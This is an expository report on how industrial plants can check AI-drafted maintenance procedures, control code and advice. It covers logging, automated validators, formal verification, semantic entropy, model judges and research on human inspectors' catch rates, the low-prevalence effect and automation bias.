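Version numbers are often incomplete even when the log has a field for them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes the model the software requested from the model that produced the response, for example "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". If a log records only the requested name, an update to the model may go unnoticed. Even the more exact name can't rule out an update, because it is only what the supplier's server reports. The plant also has to number the versions of its own prompts, since a small change in wording can alter thousands of drafts.

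Outcomes often don't reach the AI log. The broken bolts appear in the maintenance system under a work order, while the draft appears in the AI log under a record number. Unless one system stores the other's number, someone has to match them by date and equipment. Rao and colleagues list such scattered logs among the barriers to monitoring. An empty outcome field may also mean either that the pump ran well or that nobody checked.

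The log has a third gap if the system saves only the approved text. In the plant with 50 faulty drafts in 1,000, if a reviewer corrects 45 of them, the assistant will appear to be wrong 0.5 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. A manager who trusts that figure might remove the reviewer. The log should therefore include both the model's original draft and the text the reviewer released. It will still miss corrections that technicians make in pen on the printout, unless the plant asks them to report those.

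### What review times and edit rates reveal

Very short review times are the clearest warning. A person who reads 240 words a minute needs almost four minutes for a 900-word procedure. If most approvals of such procedures come after 40 seconds, the reviewers are probably not reading them in full. But they may be reading a printed copy, or a standard text in which only two lines change, so the plant should ask them before drawing conclusions. Long review times are even weaker evidence of care, because the clock keeps running while a reviewer takes a phone call. R-07 spent more than two minutes on about 60 words and opened the source, but still missed the error.

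Edits show that someone read at least part of a draft. R-07's edit proves that she looked at step 3, but not that she looked at step 6. It helps to log changes to numbers, parts and safety steps separately from changes to wording, since a reviewer can improve the wording throughout a draft and still miss wrong torque values.

A low edit rate can mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewers approve everything. Even a healthy-looking rate leaves the catch rate open. If reviewers edit or reject exactly those drafts that they consider wrong, the share they change is

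*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*

where *b* is the base rate of errors, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Take two plants, both with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. In one, 5 per cent of drafts are faulty and reviewers catch 90 per cent of them. In the other, 10 per cent are faulty and reviewers catch half. Reviewers at both plants change 14 per cent of drafts, but out of every 1,000 drafts, 5 errors escape at one plant and 50 at the other.

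## Checking each output by machine before a person sees it

Both plants would let fewer errors through if software removed some of the faulty drafts before the reviewers read them. Some automated checks are much more reliable than others. The most reliable compare an output with something fixed, such as an equipment register or the rules of a programming language, and give the same result every time, while the least reliable use a language model to judge the output. It makes sense to run the exact checks first, because they take little computing and are rarely wrong about the one thing they test.

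### Fields, units, ranges and registers

The simplest checks need only a list or a limit. In these invented examples, each check catches one error and misses a very similar one.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schema (required fields and their types) | A work order without an equipment number | A work order with the wrong pump's number |
| Units | A torque given in bar | A torque in the right unit with the wrong value |
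| Range | 3,000 N·m for a bolt that takes at most 400 | 300 N·m for a bolt that needs 210 |
| Register look-up | Pump P-240, which does not exist | Pump P-205, which stands next to the right one |
| Recalculation | A total that does not match its items | A correct total of the wrong items |

Even the first of these checks can reveal problems. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned shift logs into summaries for the next crew. Every summary was valid JSON, a common format for labelled data, but each had at least one required section missing or empty. A crew reading one could have concluded that the previous shift had left them no tasks.

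The developers then checked each field to see whether the right value was already in the log. It was for more than half of them, so software now copies those values and the model makes only the remaining judgements, such as how to classify an event. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the system keeps the original and records the discrepancy. This redesign raised the share of complete summaries to 47 per cent, and further fixes raised it to 100 per cent.

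The test used only 15 synthetic logs, and completeness is a modest standard. When the model finds no follow-up tasks, the software now writes that it reviewed the log and found none. That is better than an empty section, but a summary that misses a real task will still pass the check.

### Rules written for one job

A company with strict conventions can write much more specific rules. For *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) worked with AKE Technologies, which builds production systems and often adapts old robot programs to new projects. The programs are written in RAPID, ABB's language for its robot arms. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model, on three kinds of change to 1,720 short movement routines, with ten attempts at each.

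Fares and Herbold built a validator from AKE's coding guidelines and feedback from its developers. It checks that the model made the requested change and no others, that the number of instructions is right, and that names follow the company's format. For a reversed route, it also checks that the start and end are swapped and that the robot makes an extra intermediate movement when it leaves its home position. The results below are for instructions in English.

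| Task | All ten attempts correct | At least one correct | None correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one setting, such as the speed | 74.1% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Add an offset movement | 39.9% | 92.0% | 8.0% |
| Reverse the route | 52.9% | 83.7% | 16.3% |

The paper calls the middle column accuracy. It describes a model that may try ten times and has a validator to pick out a correct attempt, so an engineer who asks once and uses the answer will do worse. (The running text gives the first figure as 99.63 per cent, but 99.36 per cent, from the paper's own table, fits the failure rate.)

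The study also used the validator to grade its results, so it cannot show how many faulty routines the validator let through. None of the validator's rules covers the robot's surroundings, so a routine could pass them all and still drive the arm into a new fixture.

Retrying until an attempt passes also increases the number of undetected errors that reach the engineer. Suppose that of every 100 attempts, 50 are right, 40 contain an error that the validator catches and 10 contain one that it misses. Sixty attempts pass, and 10 of those are wrong. If the model retries until all 100 routines have passed, about 17 of them will be wrong. That is far fewer than the 50 that were wrong at first, but more than the 10 that would have passed undetected without retries.

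Structural rules have a similar weakness. In *On Integrating Resilience and Human Oversight into LLM-Assisted Modeling Workflows* (Lekshmi P and Karanjkar, 2026), a production expert describes a manufacturing line in plain language and a language model turns the description into a simulation. The model may connect only tested components from a library, such as machines, buffers and conveyors. The expert inspects a diagram of the result, and software checks for isolated components and missing connections or settings.

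The researchers tried this on 35 production systems, each described once briefly and once in detail, and compared the results with correct models they had written themselves. They found no syntax errors, but the language model invented or omitted machines and connections, and it flattened nested parts of a plant into a single line. In one case it misread where two buffers belonged and added a machine that did not exist, because the library's rules did not allow the buffers to connect directly. The resulting simulation complied with the rules, so it would probably pass a structural check. An expert who knows the line could spot the invented machine in the diagram, but the study did not measure how often experts catch such errors.

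The number of errors depended heavily on the output format. For one production line with extra buffers, a list of every component and connection contained 10 errors, while a short program describing the same line contained 2. A program can use a loop to describe 100 identical machines in a few lines of code, so there are fewer places to make mistakes and the expert has less to read. These results come from one language model and were not averaged over repeated runs.

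In this workflow the software checks run only after the expert has accepted the diagram. Running them first would save the expert from inspecting diagrams that software can reject.

### Control code: compiling, running and proving

A programmable logic controller (PLC) repeats a cycle called a scan, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. A compiler can check that a generated program follows the rules of the language. A simulation shows how the program behaves with particular inputs. Formal verification covers every state that a mathematical model of the program can reach, and either proves that a requirement always holds or finds a sequence of inputs that leads to a violation.

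Compiling is a weak test for long programs, because a program that starts a pump when the tank is empty can still compile without warnings. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) reports how programs written by eight language models behaved, scan by scan, on 301 tasks. Among the shortest programs, about 91 per cent compiled and 87 per cent behaved correctly. Among the longest, 73 per cent compiled but only 49 per cent behaved correctly. One in three of the long programs that compiled did the wrong thing, compared with one in 25 of the short ones.

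Compilers can also reject correct code. *AutoPLC* (2024) found that MATIEC, an open-source compiler for PLC languages, sometimes did this. Controllers from different makers use different dialects, so a plant should compile with the software for its own controller.

Running the code catches more errors, especially if the model can use the failures to correct its work. *SemaPLC* (2026) tests an agent that does this on 65 project tasks. Without checks, the agent scored 23.1 per cent for correct behaviour over time. Checks on the specification, the compilation and the running program raised the score to 54.1 per cent, but the agent then needed about 48 model requests per task instead of 9. Nearly half of the results were still wrong. A simulation also does not test situations that nobody included in it, such as a sensor that fails halfway through a cycle.

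Formal verification can cover those situations if the model of the program includes them. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) describes PLCverif as the most mature open-source tool for PLC code. The physics laboratory CERN developed it and has used it in production since 2019. It accepts Siemens code and gives engineers ready-made patterns for stating requirements, such as that a press must never close while its guard is open.

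A proof covers only the requirements that someone has written down. If nobody wrote that the pump must stop when the tank is empty, the program can satisfy every stated requirement and still run the pump dry. The proof also applies to a formal model of the program, which may not match the code. *PLCWorld* (2026), which tests generated programs in simulated plants, gives the example of LLM4PLC, an earlier system for generating PLC code, which formally checks a model that the language model wrote from its plan. The finished program goes through a separate compiler check, which accepted 99 of 100 programs. Language models may also be poor at writing formal models. *AutoPLC* reports that GPT-4o, now an old language model, struggled to produce valid ones. It is safer to have software derive the formal model from the finished code and an engineer write the requirements.

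Verification can fail even when the code is correct. The verifier may run out of time, or it may not support some instruction in the program, which *SemaPLC* counts as a failure in its strictest score. The plant should record whether the tool proved the requirement, found a violation or could not finish, since only a violation shows that something is wrong.

### Comparing a draft with its sources

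Software can check a maintenance instruction against the manual. It can compare torques, part numbers and valve names exactly, but for whole sentences it has to estimate whether the manual supports them. One method uses a natural language inference model, which is trained to predict whether one text follows from another.

Another method converts sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the sentences have similar meanings. *A Semantic Evaluation Approach for Improving the Reliability of LLM Outputs* (2026) applies this method to advice for machine-tool operators. The method compares the advice with reference sentences about the machine's condition and labels it consistent, contradictory or borderline. The researchers constructed their test sentences around typical machining situations, so the results give little indication of what share of errors the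 method would catch in real advice.

A source check cannot detect an error in the source, such as the outdated torque in record 0417. To detect that kind of error, software has to look up the revision number of each cited page in the document register.

Missing steps are also easy to overlook. If software only checks each sentence of a draft against the manual, a draft that leaves out the lock-out step will pass, because the manual supports every sentence in it. The software must also check that each mandatory step in the manual appears in the draft.

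### Asking the same question several times

If a model invents a value, it may invent a different one when given the same question again. Software can check for this by running the question repeatedly and measuring how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues applied to hallucinations in 2024, compares the meanings of the answers, so differences in wording do not count as disagreement.

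1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Software groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other.
3. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose a model gives the torque for a bolt five times. Three answers say 210 N·m in different words, one says 250 and one says 300. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

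*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

Five answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and five with different meanings give ln 5, or about 1.61. The plant would flag answers that score above some threshold between these values. Some versions do more than count the answers. The one in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, gives more weight to answers to which the model assigns a higher probability.

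Semantic entropy detects only hallucinations that change from one answer to the next, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls confabulations. It misses wrong answers that a model confidently repeats, as *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) explains. If a model reads 300 N·m in an outdated manual, it will probably give that value five times out of five and so receive an entropy of 0, the best possible score.

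Five versions of a ten-step procedure will almost certainly differ in some detail, so each may form its own group even if all five are safe. For long texts like this, it is more useful to check single facts, such as each torque or valve number.

Looser measures of agreement can miss real differences. Freeman and colleagues had a model produce a project plan repeatedly until it rated two successive versions 0.85 or higher for similarity. Some pairs reached that score even though one plan contained a setup task that the other lacked. Two versions can also agree because both leave out the same thing.

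### A second model as judge

A language model can also check whether a finished output is right. This is the most flexible method because nobody has to write a rule for each kind of error, but it is also the least dependable because the checking model can make the same mistake as the model that produced the output.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), language models used as judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. As a result, they overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own provider or family. A plant should therefore choose a judge from a different provider than the model being checked, and test the judge on outputs with known answers.

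Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For these ten, that is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5.

#### A judge at Trane Technologies

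Freeman and colleagues used a model judge to compare five ways of prompting GPT-5 for industrial tasks. For each method, they ran one task 100 times and had the same model compare the result with a plain answer to the same request.

| Procedure | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the answer until two versions are similar | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Extract the facts, then write from those alone | 34 | 25 | 41 |
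| Split the work among four specialised agents | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Add a description of each component to the sensor data | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a glossary of abbreviations | 77 | 22 | 1 |

Extracting the facts first made the answers worse because requirements such as monitoring and documentation were lost. When the researchers gave the model the original request along with the facts, its answer was better than the plain answer in 8 of 10 runs.

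Component descriptions may have received a perfect score partly because they made the answers longer, which model judges may prefer. They probably also helped the diagnoses by giving details such as a valve's normal range and the reading that signals a fault. A person who reviewed 20 of the 100 runs agreed that the diagnoses had improved, though the judge was more tolerant of wordiness than an engineer might be. An improved diagnosis can still be wrong. The 100 runs of each procedure also repeated a single prompt, so they measure how much the answers vary on one task but not how well the procedure would work on others. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that the trial needs an independent judge and more varied tasks.

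#### How well a judge agrees with people

The most relevant test of a model judge in industrial work is Trajel, a dataset of 225 recorded agent runs on 42 tasks from AssetOpsBench. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) had both a language model and a human reviewer decide whether each run contained a hallucination and, if so, what type.

In one run, the user asked about anomalies in the cooling-water flow of Chiller 6. The anomaly detector returned an empty result, but the agent answered that there were anomalies. An exact check for empty tool results would have caught this without a judge.

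The judge and the reviewers agreed on 176 of 224 runs, or 78.6 per cent. Since both found hallucinations in most runs, they would have agreed on about 61 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was 0.456.

If the reviewers' labels are right, the judge caught 141 of the 153 runs with hallucinations (92 per cent). But the published figures imply that it also wrongly flagged 36 of the 71 sound runs (51 per cent). These false alarms matter little in a dataset where two thirds of the runs are faulty. At the plant with 50 faulty drafts in 1,000, a judge with the same rates would catch 46 of them but wrongly flag about 480 correct ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

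The judge identified 82 per cent of the procedural hallucinations, such as claims of a step the agent never took, and 77 per cent of the factual ones. It identified only 19 per cent of the logical ones, where the conclusion does not follow from the evidence, and 18 per cent of the referential ones, where the agent mentions equipment or results that appear nowhere earlier in the run. The last two figures are based on about 20 runs each. Software could catch some of the referential errors by looking up each name in the trace.

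The judge may do worse in a real plant because its instructions included the expected answer to each task, which a plant would not have for a new question. The reviewers' files also contained the judge's verdict, which they were told to ignore at first. If some of them looked early, their measured agreement with the judge is too high.

AssetOpsBench marks runs in which the agent's reasoning was clear and justified. Hallucinations occurred in 9 per cent of runs with this mark and 94 per cent of runs without it. Badave and colleagues suggest using such marks to stop an agent during a run, but the framework assigns them only at the end, and nobody has yet shown that they work as well on new tasks.

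### How weakly general detectors separate right from wrong

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers to questions from science, everyday reasoning and general knowledge. It is not an industrial benchmark, and the four models that gave the answers are very small, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, but it shows that a method that makes sense in theory can fail in practice.

The score in the table is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

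| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| The model rates its own claims | 0.688 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.638 |
| Natural language inference | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 |
| Model judge | 0.510 |
| Search for evidence, then inference | 0.454 |

Cherif reversed the scores of the last three detectors because they tended to rate right answers as riskier than wrong ones. Semantic entropy did this because the small models often repeated the same popular misconception but gave correct answers in varied forms. For the last detector, the reversal lowered the overall result, which would otherwise have been 0.546. A plant would need to test such a detector on answers it had already checked to learn whether a high score suggests a right answer or a wrong one.

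The threshold for raising a flag was just as hard to transfer. The share of wrong answers ranged from 2.5 to 93 per cent across the sets of questions, and thresholds that suited the sets with many errors worked very badly on the set with few. A maintenance assistant that is wrong 5 per cent of the time is more like the set with few errors. Larger models may give better results, but a plant should use its own drafts to set the threshold.

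### What the checks leave for the reviewer

Suppose the plant with 1,000 drafts a month runs a set of these checks, which together catch 30 of the 50 faulty drafts and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 correct ones. That is fewer faulty drafts caught than the 40 assumed in the comparison of approval arrangements.

| | Faulty | Correct | Total | Share that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 | 24% |
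| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3% |

Three out of four flags are false alarms, even though the checks wrongly flag only one correct draft in ten. Several checks together can easily reach that one-in-ten rate. If ten checks each wrongly flag 1 per cent of correct drafts, independently of one another, together they wrongly flag almost 10 per cent.

It therefore helps to keep the exact checks separate. Suppose they catch 20 of the 30 faulty drafts without a false alarm. Those 20 can go straight back for correction, marked with the number or name that failed. The other 105 flags come from the less dependable checks, and only 10 of them are on faulty drafts. A reviewer who treated all 125 flags alike might start to dismiss correct flags along with the false alarms.

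A further check with a catch rate of 60 per cent should stop about 12 of the 20 faulty drafts that passed, but only if it is as good at finding these errors as the ones already caught. A second judge from the same family as the first will probably find fewer, because it tends to make the same mistakes.

The 20 faulty drafts that remain are the plausible ones. They name real pumps, give torques within the permitted range and agree with the page they cite, as record 0417 did. About one in 44 of the drafts the reviewer sees is now faulty, compared with one in 20 without the checks. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

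## How well people catch defects and wrong advice in inspection and process control

It is easier to measure how well people find bad parts than how well they find bad instructions, because measuring a part can show whether it was bad. Researchers have studied industrial inspectors since the early twentieth century, and the findings are a reasonable starting point for judging any reviewer, with or without a machine's help.

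### Inspectors working without AI

See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports a Sandia National Laboratories test of people who inspect parts for US nuclear weapons. In the test, 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. Their catch rate was 85 per cent, but they also rejected 35 per cent of the acceptable parts.

*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) describes the plan for a test of experienced inspectors. Participants had to have inspected parts routinely for at least a year, and they practised the task until they reached 90 per cent accuracy. They inspected small foil tabs for components that have to detonate reliably, taking about a minute per tab. In the preliminary data, their accuracy ranged from roughly 10 to 90 per cent depending on the type of defect, so an average catch rate can hide a type of defect that almost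 everyone misses.

If these inspectors received 1,000 parts of which 20 were defective, the same 2 per cent as on the camera's line, they would catch 17 of the 20 but also reject 343 good parts. Only about one in 21 rejected parts would be defective. Rejecting that many good parts may be sensible for detonators, but it would ruin a maker of plastic covers.

See tested a second inspection as well, limited to parts about which the first inspector had low or medium confidence. Early results looked promising, but in the full analysis the method was neither effective nor efficient. One likely reason is that parts the first inspector judged wrongly but with high confidence never got a second inspection.

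See compares the 85 per cent with an industry average of 80. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, See, Drury and colleagues likewise put the usual error rate at 20 to 30 per cent, but the figure comes from a 1975 publication. They add that inspectors in manufacturing miss defects much more often than they raise false alarms. The Sandia inspectors did the opposite, perhaps because they knew the harm a missed defect could do. A plant should therefore treat the industry average as a rough warning and measure its own inspectors.

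A test by the US aviation regulator produced much lower catch rates. In the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), twelve working inspectors from four airlines each spent two days on ten tasks, most of them on a Boeing 737 kept for such tests. One task was to find cracks growing out from under rivet heads in metal panels. Another was to find cracked clips inside the top of the fuselage, where 24 of the 98 were cracked. The averages below are calculated from each inspector's results.

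| Task | Inspectors | Catch rate: average (range) | False-alarm rate: average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil tabs | 82 | 85% | 35% |
| Cracks at rivets | 12 | 46% (19–66%) | 3% (0.5–10%) |
| Cracked clips | 11 | 70% (50–88%) | 4% (1–16%) |

The average for the rivets is slightly too low, because one inspector mostly marked which rivets were cracked without counting the cracks at each one. The false alarms would also have been less of a problem than they seem, since all the inspectors said they would want an instrument to confirm their findings.

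Inspectors' scores at finding cracks at rivets did not predict their scores at finding cracked clips. The inspector who found the fewest cracks at the rivets, 22 of 117, found 19 of the 24 cracked clips with only one false alarm. A plant that tests a reviewer on lubrication procedures therefore learns little about how well she reviews electrical isolation procedures.

Good inspectors are also hard to identify in advance. When the FAA tested 24 more people on the same panels, 12 qualified inspectors found 50 per cent of the cracks, and 12 mechanics and other maintenance staff found 45 per cent. Ann Speed, one of See's co-authors, has studied more than 1,000 airport screeners and found no test or group of tests that explains more than 4 per cent of the variation in their accuracy.

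### Failing to see a defect and failing to recognise it

Colin Drury, who spent decades studying inspection, divides the task into search and decision. An inspector first has to notice something unusual and then has to judge whether it is a defect. If *s* is the chance of noticing a defect and *d* the chance of judging it correctly once noticed, then

catch rate = *s* × *d*

The FAA filmed its inspectors examining rivets to estimate separately how often they noticed a cracked rivet and how often they then recognised the crack. The analysts counted a rivet as noticed if the inspector paused and moved the flashlight or his head for another view. In the eleven usable sets of films, inspectors noticed only 44 to 69 per cent of the cracked rivets. Two inspectors made no wrong decisions about the rivets they noticed but still caught only about half of the cracks (53 per cent for one of them). The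 weakest inspector noticed a similar share, 49 per cent, but recognised fewer than half of those as cracked and so caught only about a fifth.

This method probably overestimates the share of search errors slightly. An inspector could notice a mark and dismiss it without a visible pause, and the analysts would then record that he never saw it.

Finding one defect can also end the search for others. A crack on the test aircraft had broken a frame in two, and all twelve inspectors reported it. Only three reported another clearly visible crack about five inches above it. At least one inspector moved on deliberately, because he expected the repair to cover the whole frame. Someone who reviews maintenance drafts may similarly send a draft back after the first glaring error without reading the rest. This does no harm as long as somebody reads the corrected version in full.

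Inspectors can detect a defect and still misjudge it. Claims Journal's *How Cracks in Jet Engines Elude Exams, With Deadly Results* (2021) describes a crack in a jet engine blade that was nearly a tenth of an inch long by July 2015. The crack showed up on the testing equipment of Pratt & Whitney, the engine's maker, but an inspector attributed it to paint used in the inspection. The blade went back into service and broke two and a half years later.

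The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed poorly developed guidelines and a lack of training. It also found that engineers gave inspectors no feedback to help them tell real flaws from false alarms. The inspector had already found the crack, so telling him to look harder would not have helped.

### When defects are rare

In the FAA's test, about one clip in four was cracked. Defects are much rarer on most production lines, and this alone makes people miss a larger share of them. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues were the first to study this effect in visual search experiments. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in their experiments missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did, although the targets were no harder to see.

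*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this task as an artificial version of baggage screening. Training doesn't seem to remove the low-prevalence effect, since later studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found it in radiologists and airport screeners too.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which may all be partly right:

- People give up sooner because they have learned that there is usually nothing to find. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most of the misses to incomplete searches, in which the person never inspects the target.
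- People get used to pressing the "nothing there" key and press it too early. In that case, a chance to correct the answer would help.
- Their thoughts drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. They consider mind wandering the main cause, as their title indicates.
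- People demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Psychologists call this a criterion shift, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, examine it across many experiments.

The effect creates a problem for any plant that filters outputs before people see them. In the plant with 1,000 drafts, automated checks reduced the number of faulty drafts reaching the reviewer unflagged from 50 to 20. Assume that someone corrects every draft the checks catch. A reviewer who caught 90 per cent without the checks let 5 errors escape. With the checks, she also lets 5 escape if her catch rate falls to *c*, where

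20 × (1 − *c*) = 5, so *c* = 75 per cent

If her catch rate falls further than that, more errors escape with the checks than without them. Making errors rare can do more harm when the reviewer is better. A reviewer who caught only 60 per cent before the checks let 20 errors escape, so even if she stopped reading once they were introduced, no more errors would escape than before.

The plant can't predict the size of the fall from Wolfe's result. He compared 50 per cent with 1 per cent, a much larger change than the drop in the plant's share of faulty drafts from 5 to 2.3 per cent. His searchers also looked for a known kind of object in a picture, whereas a reviewer spends six minutes on a procedure that could be wrong in many ways, so the effect on her could be weaker or stronger.

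### Factory workers with an AI's verdict

When a machine searches for defects, the person's job shifts towards deciding whether the machine is right. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested this in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) with 48 employees of a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, who averaged almost 14 years of work experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing component.

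An AI system gave every image a score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. One group saw only the score, while the other also saw a heat map highlighting areas where the board seemed to differ from a defect-free one.

| | Defects caught | Sound boards rejected | Wrong AI verdicts overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
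| AI alone | 92.9% | 1.7% | – |
| Workers with the score | 82.0% | 4.8% | 86.4% |
| Workers with score and heat map | 93.0% | 0.4% | 96.9% |

Senoner and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards caught and the share of sound boards approved. The middle column is calculated from that figure.

The workers who saw only the score caught fewer defects than the AI would have caught without them. Their main mistake was to overrule the AI when it was right, which they did in 6.5 per cent of cases, against 1.4 per cent for the group with heat maps. Automation bias therefore can't explain their result. Without an explanation of the AI's verdicts, they apparently could not tell which ones to trust. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether seeing only the score was better or worse than having no help.

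The high percentages in the last column of the table rest on very few images. Judging by its accuracy, the AI was wrong about 5 times in 200, missing two defects and rejecting three sound boards. The gap between 86.4 and 96.9 per cent is therefore about half an image per worker. All the workers also saw the same AI errors, and a different set might have been much harder to recognise.

Two other features of the experiment make it easier than factory work. One board in seven was defective, so defects were too common for the rare-target effect to matter much. The researchers also excluded two workers who approved every board and six who ran out of time. This is a normal precaution, and the main results held when these workers were included. But a plant cannot exclude a reviewer who approves everything, and that person may be the one on duty.

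Senoner and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other groups. Untrained people recruited online caught 11.3 percentage points more defects with heat maps, close to the factory workers' gain of 11.0, so the benefit did not depend on knowing the product.

The other repetition, with 113 US radiologists, is less encouraging. They looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with help from a weaker AI, which found only 71.4 per cent of the cases on its own. The radiologists found 90.4 per cent with or without heat maps. The heat maps reduced their false alarms from about 32 to 23 per cent of the healthy X-rays, but the radiologists also overruled fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts, 50.8 per cent with the heat map compared with 57.7 per cent when they saw only its score.

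Here too the AI was wrong on only about five images, so the difference is small, and the paper gives no significance test. Still, the difference is in the opposite direction from the factory result. A heat map shows where the AI found something, which helps if the person can see at a glance whether a component is missing. On an X-ray, a highlighted shadow may look convincing even when it is harmless, and the map offers little help with a lesion that the AI overlooked.

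### Less effort beside a reliable partner

The Siemens workers saw the AI's score as they judged each board. In other plants, a machine inspects the parts first and a person inspects them again. The second inspection may be less thorough because people sometimes work less hard in a team than alone, which psychologists call social loafing.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether this also happens when people work with a robot. One group searched circuit boards for defects on their own. The other group received boards that a fairly reliable robot had already inspected. The few defects that the robot misses are the most informative, because a person who has stopped searching properly will not find them.

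People appear to slacken more when their partner is more reliable. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier experiments that found no loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and others in which people worked harder when their partner was poor. Its own double-inspection experiment therefore used a scripted, highly reliable first inspector to make loafing as likely as possible. If this pattern holds for machines, loafing by reviewers becomes a greater concern as a plant's tool gets more reliable.

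Suppose a machine catches 90 per cent of defects and a person working alone catches 80 per cent. If the person is just as good at finding the defects the machine missed, the two together catch 98 per cent, and 20 defects in 1,000 escape. If the person's catch rate falls to 60 per cent when working with the machine, 40 escape. The second inspection is still worth having, since 100 would escape with the machine alone, but a plant that measured its inspectors working alone would expect 20 defects to escape instead of 40.

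The figure of 80 per cent may be too high even if the inspector works as hard as ever, because the machine removes the easy defects and leaves fewer, subtler ones. To isolate loafing, an experiment needs to compare inspectors working with the machine to inspectors working alone on the same few, subtle defects.

### Operators and wrong advice in process control

Control-room operators watch the temperatures, flows and pressures of a constantly changing process while automatic systems handle most of the control. An AI aid may diagnose faults or recommend a response. The best-known doubt about this arrangement comes from Lisanne Bainbridge and long predates today's AI. As Naito (2026) summarises her argument in *Flow-by-Flow*, automation leaves people with the tasks that suit them least, namely monitoring a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in unfamiliar ways.

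The argument is roughly that engineers automate the situations they understand, so the operator is left mostly with those that nobody could foresee or solve in advance. Because the automation handles everything routine, she rarely controls the process by hand. When it fails, she therefore has to handle the hardest cases with little practice.

If a plant has one process upset a week and five shift crews, each crew deals with about ten upsets a year without automation. If automation handles all but one of the year's upsets, each crew deals with one every five years, and that one is likely to be unusual.

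This doesn't prove that the automation makes the plant less safe. If crews used to mishandle 5 per cent of 50 upsets a year, they mishandled an average of 2.5. If they now face one upset a year and have a 50 per cent chance of mishandling it, the average falls to 0.5. Whether the plant is safer depends on how bad the remaining upset can get, because one destroyed reactor is worse than several spoiled batches.

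An operator using an AI aid can make two kinds of error, which need different remedies. Suppose a cooling pump is failing and the temperature is rising slowly.

- **Failure to notice.** The aid gives no warning, and the operator doesn't spot the rise among dozens of readings. This resembles a search error at the rivets.
- **Failure to verify.** The aid reports a stuck valve. The operator sends a technician to the valve without looking at the pump's motor current, which would have shown the real cause. She knew something was wrong and knew where the evidence was, but did not check it.

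The experiments on rare targets apply only partly to the first kind of failure. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screeners examine an image that stays in view until they move on. In older research on vigilance, people watched for signals that appeared only briefly. A control room has both kinds of signal, since a temperature curve stays on the screen while an alarm can scroll out of sight. Automation also gives the operator less to do, and See and colleagues warn that an inspector who only supervises a machine becomes more prone to lapses of attention.

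It is easy to understand why operators fail to verify an aid's output. If the aid is right 99 times out of 100, 99 of every 100 checks only confirm its output, and each check takes time while the temperature rises. The operator therefore learns from experience that checking is a waste of time.

A run of correct advice is weaker evidence of an aid's reliability than it feels. If an aid is wrong with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance that it is right 50 times in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. An aid that is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, or about once in 17 cases, still has a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record over 50 cases. Those 50 cases may also have been easier than most.

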